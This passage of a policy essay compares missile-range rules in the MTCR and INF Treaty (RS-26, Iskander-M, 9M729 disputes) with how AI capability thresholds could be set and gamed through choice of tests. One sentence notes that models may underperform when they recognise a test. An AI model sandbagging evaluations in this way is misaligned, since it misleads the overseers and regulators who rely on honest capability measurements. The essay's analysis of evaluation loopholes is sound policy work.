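In the best-known disagreement about Category I, the United States disputed whether large surveillance and attack drones should face the same presumption of denial as missiles. The disagreement has little to do with engineering, since hardly anyone doubts that these drones can far exceed the threshold of 500 kg carried for 300 km.

The United States first tried to change the common rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, American officials presented a white paper at the regime's annual meeting in 2017. They proposed Category II treatment for drones below a certain maximum speed at a meeting of technical experts in March 2018. The proposal included a method for determining that speed, which the Annex lacked, and a definition of "cruise missile". It would not have applied to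 cruise missiles or relaxed the treatment of complete production facilities.

The other members did not reach consensus on the proposal, and in July 2020 the United States adopted on its own the proposed limit of 800 km per hour. Item 1.A.2 of the March 2024 Annex still covers reconnaissance drones that meet the payload and range limits, with no exception for slow ones.

According to a trade-law site's entry on the regime, President Biden issued a memorandum on 3 January 2025 directing agencies to be more flexible in their case-by-case review of certain Category I military exports. In September the second Trump administration went further and began to review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of crewed military aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover.

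Defenders of these changes have a reasonable case. The founders wrote the rule in 1987 with missiles in mind, before large armed drones were common. A slow drone that returns to its runway is closer to an aircraft than to a cruise missile, and air defences can shoot it down more easily. American officials also argued that the restraint achieved little, because buyers Washington turned down went to suppliers outside the regime and American companies lost the business. The handbooks offer some support for this. The chapter on Item 19 lists China, Iran, Israel and North Korea among the countries whose companies make such missiles or drones, and none of the four is among the regime's 35 partners.

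The American approach weakens the common rule, because Russia is also a partner and can interpret the guidelines for its own convenience, just as the United States has. A speed limit agreed by all the members would have been a sensible correction to a rule that covered more than intended, but the same limit adopted by one exporter looks like an exemption for its own products, whatever its technical merits. Still, American officials were at least candid about range. They argued that other features of the drones made a range of 300 km or more less dangerous, and critics could answer that argument on its merits.

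### An AI threshold for what a capable actor could achieve

An AI threshold of this kind would count what a specified actor could get from a model, whether or not anyone has yet obtained it. Let E be the set of methods open to that actor within a stated budget, and let s(e) be the model's score on a task when the actor uses method e. The model's capability is then

C = the maximum of s(e) over every method e in E

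and the model is over the threshold when C reaches the set level. Under the tested-performance rule, the maximum covered only the methods that testers happened to try.

The MTCR's technical notes are a useful guide to what drafters of an AI capability threshold would have to settle. Full tanks correspond to using all the computing time, attempts and tools allowed, and the best trajectory corresponds to the best available prompting and software around the model. The standard atmosphere corresponds to a fixed set of tasks and a fixed computing environment, so that two laboratories measure the same thing.

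The note on operational restrictions raises the question of whether AI safeguards should count as limits on what a model can do. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run filters that block some of the answers. For most thresholds, these safeguards should not count, because the threshold is meant to decide which models need them. If drafters measured a model with its safeguards on, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold because of those safeguards, and the company would then be free to remove them. Testers should measure the model without its refusals and filters, and judge separately whether the safeguards are strong enough.

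Defining the actor is harder than anything in the MTCR. A rocket has a maximum range because its tanks hold a fixed amount of propellant. An AI model has no such limit, so the rule has to specify a budget as well as an actor. For example, a model might be over the threshold if three experienced security engineers could use it to break into a specified kind of defended network, given one month, $50,000 of computing time and any publicly available tools. The figures would be lower in a rule aimed at lone criminals and much higher in one aimed at hostile governments. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which of these dangers matter, because testing can't settle that.

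The rule also needs a way to estimate performance that nobody has demonstrated. For a rocket, a few masses and speeds are enough to estimate range to within perhaps a third. No comparable equation exists for AI models, so evaluators have to start from test results and add an allowance for what a better team might have found. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60, the best result so far is 52 and the regulator adds 10 points. The model then counts as a 62 and exceeds the threshold. If the regulator reduces the allowance for developers who test thoroughly, with outside experts and the full budget, a developer who thinks its model is safe has a reason to pay for such testing. A rule based only on tested performance creates the opposite incentive. The size of the allowance would still be a matter of judgement, and developers and regulators would argue about it as governments have argued about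 exhaust speeds and cruising altitudes.

What belongs in E also depends on how the company supplies the model. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, it can control who trains the model further and for what purpose. If it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, much as Iraq rebuilt its Scuds, and usually with less trouble. The MTCR can leave such modifications out of its definition of range because the buyer's government has signed a promise not to make them. People who download a model give no enforceable promise, so for models with published weights, the threshold itself would have to count whatever the actor could achieve by retraining within the budget.

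## Whether a party can escape a limit by choosing its tests

A rule that relies on test results gives whoever runs the tests some control over the outcome. The INF Treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in tests, so a state could keep a missile out of the ban by never flying it as far as 500 km. It could also keep a missile out by flying it once beyond 5,500 km, the treaty's upper limit, and then testing it at any shorter distance. Critics accused Russia of using both methods, with different missiles.

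### One long flight: the RS-26 Rubezh

The Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology began developing the RS-26 Rubezh, a solid-fuel missile, in 2008. According to *RS-26 Rubezh*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS, the first launch failed after 8 km in September 2011. In May 2012 a second missile flew about 5,800 km, from Plesetsk in northern Russia to the Kamchatka peninsula. Russia then moved the tests to a shorter route, from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia to Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan, and flew the missile about 2,000 km in October 2012, June 2013 and March 2015. *Russia's November 21 Missile Attack on Dnipro* (Rehbein and Swegle, 2025) lists a fourth short flight, in December 2013, and gives the long flight as 5,700 km. By either figure, the long flight exceeded the treaty's upper limit by 300 km or less.

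The order of the flights mattered. If Russia had started with a 2,000 km flight, the missile's range under the treaty would have been 2,000 km, and the flight would have been a violation. After May 2012 the range was 5,800 km, and no later flight could lower it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* recounts that American officials had discussed this possibility in 1988. Senators asked whether the Soviet Union could build a missile much like the banned SS-20, fly it beyond 5,500 km and then test it at shorter ranges. Glitman, the chief American negotiator, replied that a single flight beyond 5,500 km would make it a strategic missile, outside the treaty, however many shorter flights followed. The State Department later qualified his answer in a letter, saying that the short-range version could count as a new type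 under the treaty if the long flight used a different configuration, such as fewer warheads. The department did not say in the letter whether the Soviets agreed.

Critics accused Russia of using one flight to exempt the RS-26 from the treaty. After the March 2015 test, the Washington Free Beacon's *Russia Again Flight Tests New ICBM to Treaty-Violating Range* repeated an American official's earlier claim about the missile. The official had said the intelligence community believed it was an intermediate-range missile that Russia was calling an intercontinental one (an ICBM) because it would otherwise violate the treaty. The article wrongly says that a missile's first flight decides its class, when the treaty used the longest. A congressional aide had made a similar complaint to The Washington Times (2013), saying that the RS-26 "can't be both" an ICBM, as the State Department accepted, and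 a weapon against missile defences in Europe, as Russia advertised.

Hans Kristensen, an analyst of nuclear forces, thought that it could. His *Russian Missile Test Creates Confusion and Opposition in Washington*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the US Navy had flown a Trident II submarine missile only 2,200 km, although its range is well over 7,400 km. Nobody called the Trident an intermediate-range weapon. This example is weaker than it seems, because the treaty covered only ground-launched missiles. His other example is stronger because it involves an undisputed land-based ICBM, the SS-25, which Russia fired from Kapustin Yar in June 2012 to gather data on getting past missile defences. Russia tests its missile-defence radars at Sary Shagan, which is a good reason to aim a new warhead there. Rehbein and Swegle suggest that Russia also used the inland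 route to keep the new warheads away from the foreign ships that monitor tests off Kamchatka.

Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, argued more broadly that nothing prohibited Russia from flying an ICBM a short distance, and that nearly all ICBMs can hit targets much closer than 5,500 km. The Soviet SS-19, for example, could hit targets 1,000 to 11,000 km away. He also expected the RS-26, once deployed, to count under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited U.S. and Russian long-range nuclear forces.

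These replies show that short flights prove nothing by themselves. But the SS-19 could fly twice as far as the INF Treaty's upper limit, while the RS-26 barely exceeded it. In *Russia and the INF Treaty* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), Jeffrey Lewis called the RS-26 an "intermediate-range ICBM", a two-stage missile that barely reaches intercontinental range, depending on its payload. He noted that the SS-20 was likewise a two-stage version of a longer-range missile, the SS-16.

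Accounts of the payloads conflict. CSIS reports that the long flight carried a single light warhead and the October 2012 flight a heavier payload. The Congressional Research Service, relying on press reports and outside analysts, says that the first three missiles each carried one warhead and that only the June 2013 missile carried something new, possibly several warheads. Rehbein and Swegle doubt that the RS-26 could have flown 5,500 km with several warheads aboard. They write that "one payload's ICBM may be different payload's IRBM" (intermediate-range ballistic missile). If Russia did change the payload, the State Department's 1988 letter gave Washington grounds to call the short-range version a separate, banned type.

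The United States never officially accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with the RS-26. A State Department official told the Free Beacon in 2015 that the RS-26 tests were not subject to the treaty. In its 2017 and 2018 compliance reports, the United States accused Russia of a violation involving a cruise missile, the 9M729, and specified that this missile was not the RS-26.

In exchange for the exemption, each deployed RS-26 was supposed to use up part of Russia's allowance under New START. This would have constrained Russia little, because it was already below the limit on deployed weapons, as Kristensen noted. In 2017 Podvig described a way Russia might avoid even that constraint. New START treated a new missile as a "prototype" as long as its owner had launched no more than 20 and deployed no launchers for it. A prototype's characteristics, such as its length and number of warheads,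 became fixed under the treaty only when its owner declared it a new type of ICBM. Podvig thought Russia could argue that a prototype's demonstrated range did not count either. The RS-26 would then not be an ICBM under New START, but Russia could still cite the 2012 flight to keep it out of the INF Treaty.

Russia had planned to show the RS-26 to American inspectors in November 2015, as New START required for a new type, but it cancelled the exhibition. Podvig guessed that the two governments had some understanding that the missile was an ICBM. Neither government had to settle the question, because in 2018 Russia dropped the missile from its armament plan, reportedly to pay for the Avangard glide vehicle.

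An achievable-performance rule would not have closed this loophole on its own. With a light enough payload, the RS-26 could fly about 5,800 km, so a rule that counted its maximum achievable range would also have put it outside the ban. The loophole arose because the ban classified missiles by maximum range and had an upper limit. Drafters could have closed it by measuring range with a stated payload, such as the heaviest one the owner had flown. They could also have dropped the upper limit, as in the MTCR, where flying farther never takes a missile off the control list.

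### The link to Oreshnik

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a missile from Kapustin Yar at a factory in Dnipro, Ukraine, about 800 km away. President Putin described the strike as a test of a medium-range missile called Oreshnik. The Pentagon assessed that the design was based on the RS-26, according to *Oreshnik in Belarus* (2025), while Ukrainian military intelligence linked it to a different project, Kedr. CSIS's *Oreshnik* describes it as "likely" a modified RS-26 and cites American range estimates of 3,500 to 5,470 km, all below the old INF ceiling.

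Later evidence suggests that Oreshnik is related to the RS-26, but doesn't settle exactly how. Luftlage's *The Missile That Came In from the Cold* argues from debris and the apparent size of the launcher that Oreshnik uses the second and third stages of Yars, the ICBM from which Russia says it developed the RS-26. The launcher's dimensions are rough because they come partly from a scale model in the Belarusian president's office. Ukrainian specialists who examined wreckage from a January 2026 strike dated the missile's assembly to 2017, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Wreckage analysis reveals Russia's new Oreshnik missile uses 2017 technology* (2026), which cites Reuters. The INF Treaty was still in force that year, and Russia had not yet dropped the RS-26.

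If Oreshnik was developed from the RS-26, the critics were probably right about what the RS-26 was useful for. The earlier flights still would not have been a breach, because range under the treaty depended on distance flown, not military purpose. Even an Oreshnik built in 2017 would have been hard to challenge. Under the treaty, it would have had a range of 5,800 km if it was the same type as the RS-26, and no defined range if it was a new type that nobody had flown.

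### Staying under 500 km: the Iskander-M and the Precision Strike Missile

The 9M723, the ballistic missile of Russia's Iskander-M system, entered service in 2006. It descends from the SS-23, which the INF Treaty had banned by name. Because the 9M723 was a new type, the treaty judged its range only by its flights, which Russia kept short. In an exercise in September 2017 the missile flew close to 500 km, according to CSIS's *Iskander-M Missile Tested in Russian Exercise* (2017). The Congressional Research Service concluded that the missile raised no compliance issue, because Russia had never tested it to 500 km.

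The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann argues in The Insider's *With neighbors like these* that the 9M723 can almost certainly fly more than 500 km on its most efficient trajectory, especially with a lighter nuclear warhead. He accepts that Russia avoided a material breach by testing the missile below the limit, but thinks Russia violated the spirit of the treaty. *The Iskander-M and Iskander-K*, a profile from the British defence institute RUSI, estimates a range of roughly 500 km with a 700 kg warhead, and up to double that with a different warhead and trajectory. It adds that a Russian general tacitly admitted as much in 2007.

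Changing the warhead alone seems unlikely to double the range. The lightest warhead in RUSI's profile weighs 480 kg. In the simplified rocket used earlier to illustrate the MTCR rule, cutting the payload from 700 kg to 480 kg adds only about a quarter to the range. The rest would have to come from a still lighter warhead or from a different trajectory. The 9M723 normally flies a flattened path, which helps it evade defences but shortens its range somewhat.

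In August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence published lower figures of 390 km for the older 9M723-1 and 550 km for a new version with a larger engine (Altman and Rogoway, 2026, *Russia Is Now Using Longer-Range Iskander Ballistic Missiles*). If the older missile could fly 1,000 km, it is hard to see why Russia would need a larger engine to reach 550 km. But the 390 km figure doesn't fit the 2017 exercise, and may be the missile's range as Russia usually loads and flies it in Ukraine. It is reasonable to suspect that the 9M723 could somewhat exceed 500 km, but the evidence that it could fly twice that far is weaker.

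The United States designed a missile to the same limit, but said so publicly. The Army originally wanted its Precision Strike Missile to reach at most 499 km, according to Defense News' *US Army's Precision Strike Missile breaks distance record in flight test* (2021). The prototype first flew in December 2019, four months after the treaty ended, so none of its tests could have violated it. With the treaty gone, the Army lifted the cap. On 13 October 2021, it fired the missile from California over the Pacific. Brigadier General John Rafferty told Janes that this was "our max range shot to help us figure out" how far the baseline version could go.

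The next day the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, announced a flight "exceeding maximum threshold" but gave no distance (Lockheed Martin, 2021). In November General Mike Murray said that the Army had lost telemetry at about 499.2 km and still did not know how far the missile had flown (Roque, 2021). He was confident that it had flown farther (Breaking Defense, 2021). Under the treaty, the last American reading would have been about 800 metres short of a violation, and the two governments might have argued about how far the missile flew after that.

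The Army was free to change the missile once the treaty ended, so the flight doesn't prove that the original design could exceed 500 km. But it shows how much one test could matter under the treaty's type rules, which applied to launchers as well as missiles. The Army fired the missile from HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, reports Russia's complaint that under the old treaty this would have brought every HIMARS launcher under the ban.

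| Missile | Known flights | Under a tested-performance rule | Under an achievable-performance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-26 | One of 5,700–5,800 km, several of about 2,000 km | Outside the INF ban | Outside at its best range; possibly inside if the rule sets a heavy payload |
| Iskander-M (9M723) | Up to nearly 500 km while the treaty was in force | Outside | Probably inside |
| Precision Strike Missile, as first specified | None before the treaty ended | Outside | Outside if its true maximum was 499 km |

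None of the three missiles is clear evidence of a breach. Designing up to a limit is lawful, and drafters should expect it, since a military allowed a range of 499 km will usually want all of it. Suspicion begins when the owner seems to know that a missile can do more than its tests show. That suspicion has no legal effect under a tested-performance rule, even if it is well founded, but under an achievable-performance rule the main question becomes what the missile can do, and someone has to settle it with engineering estimates.

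### A developer's choice of tests

A developer that tests its own AI model chooses the tasks, the tools and the effort, so it largely determines the recorded result. The Iskander-M is a closer parallel than the RS-26, because an AI capability threshold normally has no upper limit that a model could escape by exceeding. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60 on a set of hacking tasks. The model scores 54 with basic tools, and the developer's engineers expect better tools to add several points, but they stop testing and record the 54. The record is accurate, and the developer has complied with a tested-performance rule. It could have lowered the score further by testing an early version of the model or choosing tasks that it expected the model to fail.

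Companies do choose which version of a model to submit when the score matters to them. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and it came second. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and labelled it experimental. The version it released to the public ranked far lower. A developer facing a capability threshold would want a low score rather than a high one, but it can get that score in the same way, by choosing which version to test.

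Companies' safety policies leave them plenty of room for such choices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The median for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, was 17 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored only 39 percent on that part. Companies often defined their thresholds with words like "severe" and qualified important commitments with phrases like "as appropriate".

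The study assessed written promises, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than it promises. But if the promise is vague, outsiders can't tell whether the tests the company chose fulfill it. The law can encourage vague promises. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own policy. A company that commits to a detailed testing plan can be caught breaking it, so without a minimum standard, the safest course is to promise little.

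Models may also underperform when they recognise a test, which can produce a misleadingly low score even if the developer wanted an accurate one.

### Whether minimum test requirements repair the rule

Minimum test requirements would have been awkward in the INF Treaty. To find out whether the Iskander-M could exceed 500 km, the treaty would have had to require Russia to fly it with a light warhead on its longest-range trajectory. If it then flew 600 km, the required test would itself have been a violation. AI testers rarely face this problem. They can usually run a model on dangerous tasks inside an isolated computer system, so a regulator can require a full-strength test without causing the harm it wants to prevent.

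The requirements would have to take the most important choices away from the developer. They would specify which version of the model to test (normally the most capable one, with its refusals removed), which tools to allow, and how many attempts to permit. Someone other than the developer would select the tasks. A regulator could begin with practices that some companies already follow, since Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best practices of all its peers would score 54 percent overall, three times the median.

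The requirements should also specify when testers may stop, because a developer that can stop at any time can do so just below the threshold. They could make testers use the whole budget regardless of early results, or require more testing after a near miss. If any score within 10 points of the threshold led to a second round, with an outside team and a larger budget, the developer with the score of 54 would gain nothing by stopping there. It could aim for 49 instead, but it would have to hold back more effort, and an auditor with access to the test records would have a better chance of noticing.

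Requirements like these bring a tested-performance rule close to an achievable-performance rule, because the rule then applies to what a model can do under stated conditions. A determined user could still get better performance than those conditions allow, and this gap tends to grow after the test as people build better tools around the same model. A minimum test therefore needs an expiry date, after which the developer has to repeat it with the tools then available.

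## Whether a breach can be proved: the dispute over the Russian 9M729 missile

Under the INF Treaty, a cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out, so short test flights could not keep it out of the ban as they could a new ballistic missile such as the Iskander-M. The United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile from the Novator design bureau in Yekaterinburg. Russia gave its range as 480 km. In October 2025, six years after the dispute helped end the treaty, a military source told Reuters that a 9M729 had flown more than 1,200 km to a target in Ukraine.

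### Testing a naval missile from land

The INF Treaty banned only ground-launched missiles, so both navies could keep cruise missiles of any range. Such missiles are easier to test from a stand on land than from a ship. Under the treaty's type rules, however, one test on land might have made every missile of that type count as ground-launched.

Article VII(11) of the treaty, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), prevents this. A cruise missile fired from land does not count as ground-launched if it is launched at a test site from a fixed launcher that is used only for tests and looks different from the launchers of ground-launched missiles. The missile must also be "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode".

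Satellites can show whether a launcher is fixed and what it looks like, but not what the owner plans to do with the missile. The hardware may not reveal that either. The treaty required the United States to destroy the Gryphon, the ground-launched version of the Tomahawk missile, but let it keep the sea-launched version.

### The American account of two kinds of flight

According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the United States noticed worrying Russian activities as early as 2008, and the Obama administration began telling members of Congress about them in late 2011. It raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014, without naming the missile. The Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for such disputes, met in November 2016 and December 2017 but did not resolve the dispute. By 2018 the State Department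 was reporting that it had given Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and Russia's own designation for the launcher's chassis. It did not publish the evidence itself.

For several years, outside analysts had to guess which missile the Americans meant. Podvig thought it most likely that Russia had fired a sea-launched missile from a land launcher that did not meet the terms of Article VII(11). This would still have been a violation, though a less alarming one than a new ground-launched force would have been.

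In *Russian Cruise Missiles Revisited* (Arms Control Wonk, 2015), Jeffrey Lewis concluded that the 9M729 was a ground-launched relative of the navy's Kalibr cruise missile and that the violation was more than a technicality. A Russian institute that builds guidance systems had reported completing trials of a ground-based system with two missiles, the 9M728 and the 9M729, and the prefix "9M" marks an army missile. In late 2017 the United States confirmed that the 9M729 was the missile it considered in violation.

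*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a statement to reporters in November 2018, gives the fullest official account. Coats said that Russia began developing the missile in secret, probably by the mid-2000s, and had completed a full series of flight tests by 2015. Russia first flew the missile "well over 500 kilometers" from a fixed launcher, as Article VII(11) would allow for a naval missile, then flew it less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Together the tests gave Russia a missile that could reach the banned ranges from a mobile launcher. Coats added that Russia was also testing permitted cruise missiles from the same site and probably expected them to help hide the violation.

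The launches from a mobile launcher showed that the 9M729 was a ground-launched missile. Their length hardly mattered, since a tester can end a flight early. The launches from the fixed launcher were evidence of range, because a missile that has flown 700 km can cover at least that distance before its fuel runs out. But a breach did not legally depend on these long flights, and the United States could have proved one without them, from the missile's fuel load and the engine's fuel consumption.

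Russia also could not have used the exemption in Article VII(11) to rule out the long flights as evidence, because even a lawful flight would have shown how far the missile could go. If Russia had always intended the 9M729 for its army, the exemption did not apply, and each long flight violated the ban on flight tests.

The American case depended on the missile being the same in both sets of tests. If Russia had fired a Kalibr from the fixed launcher and a 9M729 from the mobile one, the long flights would have established the Kalibr's range but provided only weak evidence of the 9M729's. Coats said the missile was the same but did not explain how the intelligence agencies knew.

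### Russia's figures

Coats said Russia had acknowledged the missile only after the United States published its designation, and then insisted it could not reach the banned ranges. On 23 January 2019 the Russian defence and foreign ministries invited foreign military attachés and journalists to Kubinka, near Moscow, to see the missile's launcher and container. The United States and other NATO countries stayed away. Polygon Journal's *Russian Defence Ministry briefs military attaches with presentation of 9M729 missile* reproduces the main speech, by Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveyevsky, head of Russia's missile troops and artillery.

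Matveyevsky described the 9M729 as an improved version of the 9M728, the cruise missile already in service with the Iskander-M system. He said the two missiles had the same booster, main engine, fuel system and mass of fuel. A more powerful warhead and new guidance equipment made the 9M729 heavier, which he said reduced its maximum range to 480 km, 10 km less than the older missile's. He said the factory loaded the fuel, in an amount chosen to keep the missile within the treaty's limit, and troops could not add more. The new parts also made the missile longer. Its container had grown by 53 cm, and Russia had built a larger launcher, which held four missiles instead of two.

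This was the right kind of argument for a missile whose legal range depends on its fuel. If two missiles have the same engine and the same amount of fuel, the heavier one should fly slightly less far. But Matveyevsky did not say how much fuel either missile carried, and nobody can judge the size of a tank inside a closed container. The ministry showed a cutaway drawing in which the two missiles had practically the same tank, but it could not prove that the drawing was accurate.

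The speech also cited a test flight. According to TASS's *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty*, Russia told American officials that it had launched the 9M729 to its maximum range at Kapustin Yar on 18 September 2017, during the Zapad exercise, and that the missile had covered less than 480 km. One would expect a flight of that length from a missile that can go no farther, but also from a longer-range missile whose crew had programmed a short route.

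Matveyevsky's most important claim was about the earlier tests. He said Russia had launched more than 100 missiles of various kinds at Kapustin Yar from 2008 to 2014, and that every surface-to-surface missile had stayed within the treaty's limits except strategic missiles, whose launches Russia had announced to the United States. A table at the briefing listed 117 launches: 49 by the army's missile troops, 57 by the air and air-defence forces and 11 by the Strategic Rocket Forces. It had no row for the navy, although the navy must have tested the Kalibr somewhere.

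Podvig thought the briefing obliged the United States to reply in detail. It should say either that Matveyevsky's statement was false, because the 9M729 had flown well over 500 km at Kapustin Yar, or that the statement might be true but was irrelevant, because the long flights had taken place elsewhere. He doubted that they had taken place elsewhere, since Coats had spoken of tests "from the same site". He also wondered whether Matveyevsky's phrase for surface-to-surface missiles was meant to include naval ones.

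The American embassy replied the next day but did not answer Podvig's question. TASS's *US believes that Russia tested 9M729 missile for range beyond 500 km* reports that the embassy's spokesperson, Andrea Kalan, objected that Russia had controlled the display and could have altered any technical detail. Kalan added that nothing Russia did or said could change the fact that it had already tested the missile beyond 500 km, but did not say where or when it had done so.

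The United States had a reason to withhold precise dates and distances, which might have revealed how well its sensors could follow a low-flying missile. Coats had complained that Russia kept asking for information to learn how the Americans had detected the tests. But the United States had already given Russia the coordinates and, according to Coats, detailed information about the flights. Publishing the date and length of one flight would have helped independent analysts, who had to choose between two governments' assertions, and would probably have told Moscow little.

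Russia's answer was also incomplete. If the long flights had been lawful tests of the Kalibr, Russia could have said so, cited Article VII(11) and offered supporting records. Coats said Russia had refused to answer questions about the launches from the fixed launcher. Perhaps it did not want to draw attention to how similar the two missiles were.

### Counter-charges and the end of the treaty

Russia also accused the United States of violations. Russia Matters, a Harvard-based site, mentions complaints about American tests of rocket boosters and about drones, which arguably meet the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. A more serious complaint concerned the American Aegis Ashore missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland, which use a version of the Mk-41, a launcher that also fires Tomahawks from ships. TWZ's *Russia’s Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025)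 recounts that Russia argued the sites could launch Tomahawks too, which American officials denied. This dispute was again about what a system could do, since nobody claimed to have seen a Tomahawk launched from one of these sites.

According to press reports summarized by the Congressional Research Service, Russia made an offer when the two governments met in Geneva on 15 January 2019. It would display the 9M729 and show that it could not reach the banned ranges, if the United States would show that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles of those ranges. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missiles, their launchers and the supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that an inspection would not allow the United States to "confirm the distance that missile can travel".

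Thompson was right about the kind of display that Russia staged a week later. A more intrusive inspection could have revealed a good deal, because inspectors who open a missile can measure its fuel tank. To be sure that Russia had not prepared a special missile, they would have needed to choose missiles themselves from units in the field. The treaty no longer gave them that right, because its inspections had ended in 2001. The type rules gave the Americans another reason to refuse the display, because showing a 9M729 with a smaller tank could not cure a violation by another 9M729.

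By then President Trump had already announced, in October 2018, that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited both the Russian violation and the buildup of intermediate-range missiles by China, which was not a party, so settling the 9M729 dispute might not have saved the treaty. The United States suspended its participation and gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and Russia suspended its participation the same day. The treaty ended six months later, on 2 August.

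President Putin then declared a moratorium under which, as Liang describes it, Russia would not deploy missiles of the formerly banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States and its allies rejected the idea almost immediately, saying Russia had already deployed such missiles. In October 2020 Putin suggested that inspectors verify that there were no 9M729 missiles in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, in return for inspections of the Aegis Ashore sites. The Kaliningrad inspections would have checked the missiles' location, which is much easier to verify than their range.

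Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. Its foreign ministry cited the US Army's Typhon launcher, which had gone to the Philippines and then to Australia for exercises. Typhon uses a variant of the Mk-41 and can fire Tomahawks. This shows that the United States could adapt the Mk-41 to fire cruise missiles from land, but not that the sites in Romania could do so without changes.

### Estimating the range from published figures

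The strongest American evidence was classified flight data, but anyone can attempt the fuel calculation that the treaty called for. Fabian Hoffmann did so in The Insider in 2025, using published figures and some assumptions. He took the missile to be 6.73 m long without its booster and 51.3 cm in diameter, then estimated how much of the body could hold fuel. He allowed for the folded wings that pass through part of the tank section, counted about a quarter of the air-inlet section as fuel space, and subtracted 10 percent of the volume for structure, plumbing and unusable fuel. This left about 433 litres, which would hold about 407 kg of a dense missile fuel weighing 0.94 kg per litre.

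Hoffmann assumed that the 9M729 uses the same TRDD-50 engine as the Kalibr family. At its maximum thrust of 4.4 kilonewtons, this engine burns about 314 kg of fuel an hour. He estimated that the missile needs about 60 percent of that thrust to cruise at 800 km per hour, which reduces consumption to about 188 kg an hour. The range is then

R = (fuel carried / fuel burned per hour) × speed = (407 / 188) × 800

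or about 1,730 km.

By the same equation, the missile flying at 800 km per hour would burn about 118 kg of fuel in the 0.625 hours it takes to cover 500 km. To comply with the treaty, the 9M729 would therefore have had to carry less than that amount, which is 29 percent of the fuel Hoffmann thought would fit. With his allowance for structure, a tank holding 118 kg would take up about 67 cm of a body more than 6.7 m long.

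Some of Hoffmann's assumptions could be badly wrong without bringing the range under 500 km, as the following table shows. Every case in the table assumes a speed of 800 km per hour.

| Assumption | Fuel carried | Fuel burned per hour | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's figures | 407 kg | 188 kg | 1,730 km |
| Lighter fuel, at 0.80 kg per litre | 346 kg | 188 kg | 1,470 km |
| Full thrust all the way | 407 kg | 314 kg | 1,040 km |
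| Half the fuel | 204 kg | 188 kg | 870 km |
| Half the fuel and full thrust | 204 kg | 314 kg | 520 km |

Hoffmann estimated the missile's length by adding 53 cm to the 6.2 m of a similar export missile, although Russia had said that the container, rather than the missile, was 53 cm longer. He found the same dimensions in a graphic from the Russian outlet Sputnik, but did not know whether they came from officials. Still, an error of 20 or 30 cm in the length would change his range estimate by much less than the factor of three that separates it from the treaty's limit.

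The weak point is the assumption that Russia used the available space for fuel, which Lewis's 2015 article gives a reason to doubt. The export version of the Kalibr, the 3M14E, has a range of about 300 km so that Russia can sell it without violating the MTCR, while the Russian navy's version flies about 2,000 km. The two may look identical from outside, and Lewis suggested that Novator might have shortened the export version's range by fitting a smaller fuel tank.

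Hoffmann's method would probably have overestimated the range of the 3M14E export missile. Removing 53 cm of fuel-filled body from his 9M729 leaves about 334 litres, enough for roughly 1,300 km, which is more than four times the 3M14E's range. The same calculation would also put the 9M728 far over the treaty's limit. Hoffmann accepts this and thinks the 9M728 may also have been illegal. The United States never accused Russia of that, and in its compliance reports it described the offending missile as distinct from the 9M728. Either the United States overlooked or tolerated a second violation, or a missile of this shape can have a much smaller tank than its body would allow.

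Hoffmann called the 9M729 "almost certainly" non-compliant based on his calculation. The calculation shows that the missile had room for enough fuel to reach a banned range, and that the range Russia stated required an oddly small tank. This would have been a good reason to demand an inspection. But without evidence of what was inside the missile, the calculation could not rule out Matveyevsky's explanation that Russia had limited the fuel to comply with the treaty.

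Other estimates are higher than Hoffmann's but depend on similar reasoning. Lewis inferred a range of about 2,000 km or more from the missile's resemblance to the Kalibr. Douglas Barrie of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told TWZ he thought it could probably fly more than 2,000 km, and CSIS lists 2,500 km. These estimates are not independent, because analysts had the same few photographs, dimensions and related missiles to work from.

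### The missile in combat

Russia began firing the 9M729 at Ukraine regularly on 21 August 2025, 17 days after it ended its moratorium. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* cited a senior Ukrainian official as reporting 23 launches between then and the end of October. It also reported two launches in 2022. Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha confirmed that Russia was using the missile. Podvig took the timing as a sign that Russia had observed the moratorium to some extent, though it had deployed the missile long before and the 2022 launches do not fit that reading well.

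On 5 October a missile struck a house in Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv in western Ukraine, and killed five people. Ukraine's General Prosecutor's Office later told Reuters that it was a 9M729 fired from more than 1,200 km away. Photographs of the wreckage showed two fragments marked "9M729". Jeffrey Lewis examined the images with other analysts and found that the engine and other parts looked as he would expect.

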